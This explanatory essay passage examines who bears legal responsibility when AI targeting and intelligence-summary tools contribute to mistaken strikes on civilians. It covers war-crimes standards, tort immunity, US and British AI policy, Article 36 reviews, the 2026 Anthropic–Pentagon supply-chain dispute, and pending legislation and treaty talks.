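Under the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. The prosecutor normally has to prove both intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake isn't a war crime, even if it was careless. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. A commander who knew that a model often mistook ambulances for trucks, and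 used it anyway, might therefore be convicted by the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard but acquitted at the International Criminal Court.

The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fill this gap. It makes a superior liable for crimes by her subordinates if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Treating the software as a subordinate, as people sometimes suggest, wouldn't help, because software has no intent and so can't commit a crime. If the analyst who passed on the software's nomination made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. A prosecutor would then have to rely on the commander's own decisions.

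American military law has a lesser offence, dereliction of duty, that requires only negligence. In practice the consequences are often milder still. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that the crew hadn't known the building was a hospital.

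The Minab strike could end in the same way. If the school was one of the targets that commanders reportedly approved despite a warning about old records, they had reason for doubt, and checking a recent image was probably feasible. They may therefore have breached the duty to verify. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove a war crime unless the commanders knew that the building was a school or consciously accepted the risk that it was civilian.

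### One wrong recommendation, person by person

Suppose the clinic in building B7 moves across town, but the authoritative database keeps its old address. A language model summarizes the day's reports for a targeting cell. Three reports mention patients queuing outside a house at the new address, but the model leaves this out and nominates an armed pickup parked there as a target. An analyst accepts the nomination, the commander approves it, and the strike kills eight patients.

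The office that owns the database is responsible for keeping it current. If nobody there had heard about the move, the office may have done nothing wrong. A supervisor who knew the update process was broken and did not fix it could face discipline. In the Minab case, the analyst who noticed the changes did record them, so the failure lay with whoever left the two systems unconnected. That may have been a series of officials over several years, each of whom can fairly say the problem began before his appointment.

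Victims have little chance of successfully suing the supplier that trained the model or the integrator that built it into the targeting software in an American court. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the passengers sued the government and the companies that built Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 (*Koohi v. United States*). It held that the government was immune from claims over combat, and that the companies owed no duty of care to people the military directed force against, even by mistake.

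A separate defence, from the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects a military contractor from claims over a defective design. It applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company selling a general-purpose model would find it hard to show that anyone had approved a precise specification of how the model treats clinics, but it would probably still win under *Koohi*.

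Suppliers and integrators are answerable mainly to their customer. The Pentagon can enforce a contract, and if a company lied about test results to get paid, the government can sue it for fraud. In the clinic example, the integrator could say, as Palantir did after Minab, that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data. That defence would cover the old address but not the missing queue, because the three reports were in the integrator's system and the summary left them out.

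The analyst is easiest to blame because she clicked "accept". If procedure required her to open the reports and she didn't, disciplining her may be fair. But if she had two minutes and the summary looked complete, she did roughly what the system's designers expected. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for the whole system's failure as a car's front end absorbs the force of a crash.

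The commander has to justify both her approval and the arrangements she made for giving it. An investigator could ask how much time she allowed for each target, whether she required a recent image, and whether anyone had told her how often the model omits signs of civilians. The officials who bought the tool and pushed her to use it should have to answer the same questions, though investigations of a single strike don't always include them.

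The state has the broadest responsibility. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has joined, a country is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation, where the case demands it, if it violates the rules. In 1996 the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

But even the state's duty may depend on a violation. Many lawyers think an attack based on a reasonable mistake is lawful if every feasible precaution was taken, even though civilians died. If so, the eight patients' families might have no legal claim on anyone. This is the closest the law comes to Matthias's gap, and it existed before learning machines did. States could narrow it by paying victims regardless of fault, as international conventions require nuclear operators to do after accidents.

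### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which can engage only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

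When an operator clicks "accept" on a nomination, she has selected a target. The missile she then sends may fall under the directive, but the software that ranked the building first on her list doesn't, however much it influenced her. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that plan and test courses of action for commanders.

Responsibility can be unclear even for a weapon that the directive covers. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt down individual tanks in a way that violates the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the original formation is responsible. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment",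 but the US has deliberately left that phrase vague, on the grounds that the right level depends on the situation.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive that takes account of AI's growing capabilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) gives the deadline as 90 days, which fell on 3 September, with yearly reviews after that. A new version does not seem to have been announced publicly that autumn, but it may still exist, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public.

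The same memorandum ordered governance policies for all AI in national-security systems, which could cover advisory software. Edwards summarises its accountability section as prohibiting the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and mentions nothing in it about who answers for a mistaken strike.

The revised doctrine makes the omission more serious. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg, which reviewed the document. A new chapter describes a future in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them, and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

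The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout British defence, including software that only gives advice. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and get more senior approval for riskier projects. The policy also requires that humans be clearly responsible for each system and that its users have an appropriate understanding of its outputs.

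In the clinic example, this would mean a named person had accepted the risk of using a model to condense targeting reports. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its AI in 2020, but they don't by themselves create a comparable approval process. But the "appropriate" understanding JSP 936 calls for is about as vague as "appropriate" judgement and, as an internal policy, JSP 936 gives victims no right to sue. The senior officer is responsible for whether the process was sound, not for a particular strike.

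### Whether advice counts as a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" before using it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The US isn't bound by Article 36 but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Only a minority of the Protocol's members are known to carry out reviews regularly.

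Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system needs a legal review. Those who say no argue that armies don't review binoculars, maps or spreadsheets, although all of these help people choose targets. They also argue that a program that displays a list injures nobody, and that a reviewer can't tell whether it is lawful without knowing what the staff will do with the list. If every source of information counted as a means of warfare, they say, there would be too many to review.

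Others, including Klaudia Klonowska in a 2020 article, think that reviews should extend to such software. The text covers "methods" as well as weapons, and a method is a way of fighting. If a force switches from analysts who build target folders over weeks to a model that nominates a thousand targets a day, it has arguably adopted a new method, even if the missiles are the same. The software also differs from binoculars, which don't rank what they show. Reviews are meant to discover before a war that a force can't use something lawfully, and reviewers should find out if a tool regularly leaves out signs of civilians.

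The second view seems more persuasive for software that nominates or ranks targets, and the first for software that schedules fuel deliveries. A tool that summarises intelligence falls between these two cases. A state could avoid the argument by reviewing any software that can affect who is attacked, whether or not the treaty requires it. Reviewers would still need to know how the software behaves, so they would face the same shortage of test evidence as a certifier. They would also have to repeat the review when operators found new uses for the software, as Assaad and Dorsey recommend.

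### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Without clear public rules on advisory software, a supplier's contract terms may be among the few written limits on its use. Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, didn't allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that the company allow "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Hegseth's department then ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in its work.

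The department's case is about both authority and reliability. Voters can remove a government that uses force badly but not a company's board, so a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has a power for which it doesn't answer to the public. Reliability is a concern because Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into Claude. A commander can plan around a restriction in a contract, but she might discover a trained one only when the model refuses a request during an operation. Critics of language models make much the same complaint about opacity, but for the opposite purpose.

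Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions, had misused a national-security law, and had bypassed the normal procedure for cancelling a contract. There is also a practical case for letting suppliers set limits. A supplier may know more than the customer about where its model fails, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon has done.

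Two courts reached different results because they applied different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down a designation made under a law that defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". A supplier that openly enforces its contract terms didn't fit that definition. Lin also found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them.

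On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law in that case refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude manipulated it, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not this kind of risk under the law, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

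The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. But the judges also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, so a company that had agreed its restrictions with the Pentagon might be safe. Both rulings stood at the end of September. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude and barring it from defence contracts, but the appeals ruling didn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

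Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would have affected a tool that nominates targets for an officer to approve. In the clinic example, even if the Pentagon had accepted all the company's terms, the model would still have left out the queue. A limit in a private contract also lasts only until the customer changes supplier. Rules on targeting software meant to outlast a contract have to come from governments or legislatures.

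### Pending law and diplomacy

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI in the 2027 defence authorisation bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it as largely endorsing the Pentagon's use of these weapons while insisting on "ultimate human responsibility". The framework would write the directive's review process into law, require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and require the department to record failures and near misses. The bill would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets.

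The requirement that systems keep records of "target selection data and logic" would matter a great deal for opaque models if the final text applied it to advisory software. A rule-based system could comply exactly. Whether a log of a language model's written reasoning complied would depend on how "logic" was interpreted, and a lenient reading would accept a plausible explanation as a record.

Enforcement is another weakness. The bill makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that these systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

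The House narrowly passed its version of the defence policy bill on 22 July. It would create a programme to report and fix AI incidents across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate failed to open debate on its bill in July and hadn't returned to it by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that committee staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. On 1 December, lawmakers were still trying to add chip export restrictions to the compromise, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

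If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The framework might still survive, because its text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Democrats won the Senate in November, and Reed is in line to lead the committee that will write the next bill.

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference met in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

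The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest.

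*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the talks concern autonomous weapons. A country could therefore accept even the ban the Red Cross wants and keep using a language model to nominate people for attack, as long as an officer approved each name.
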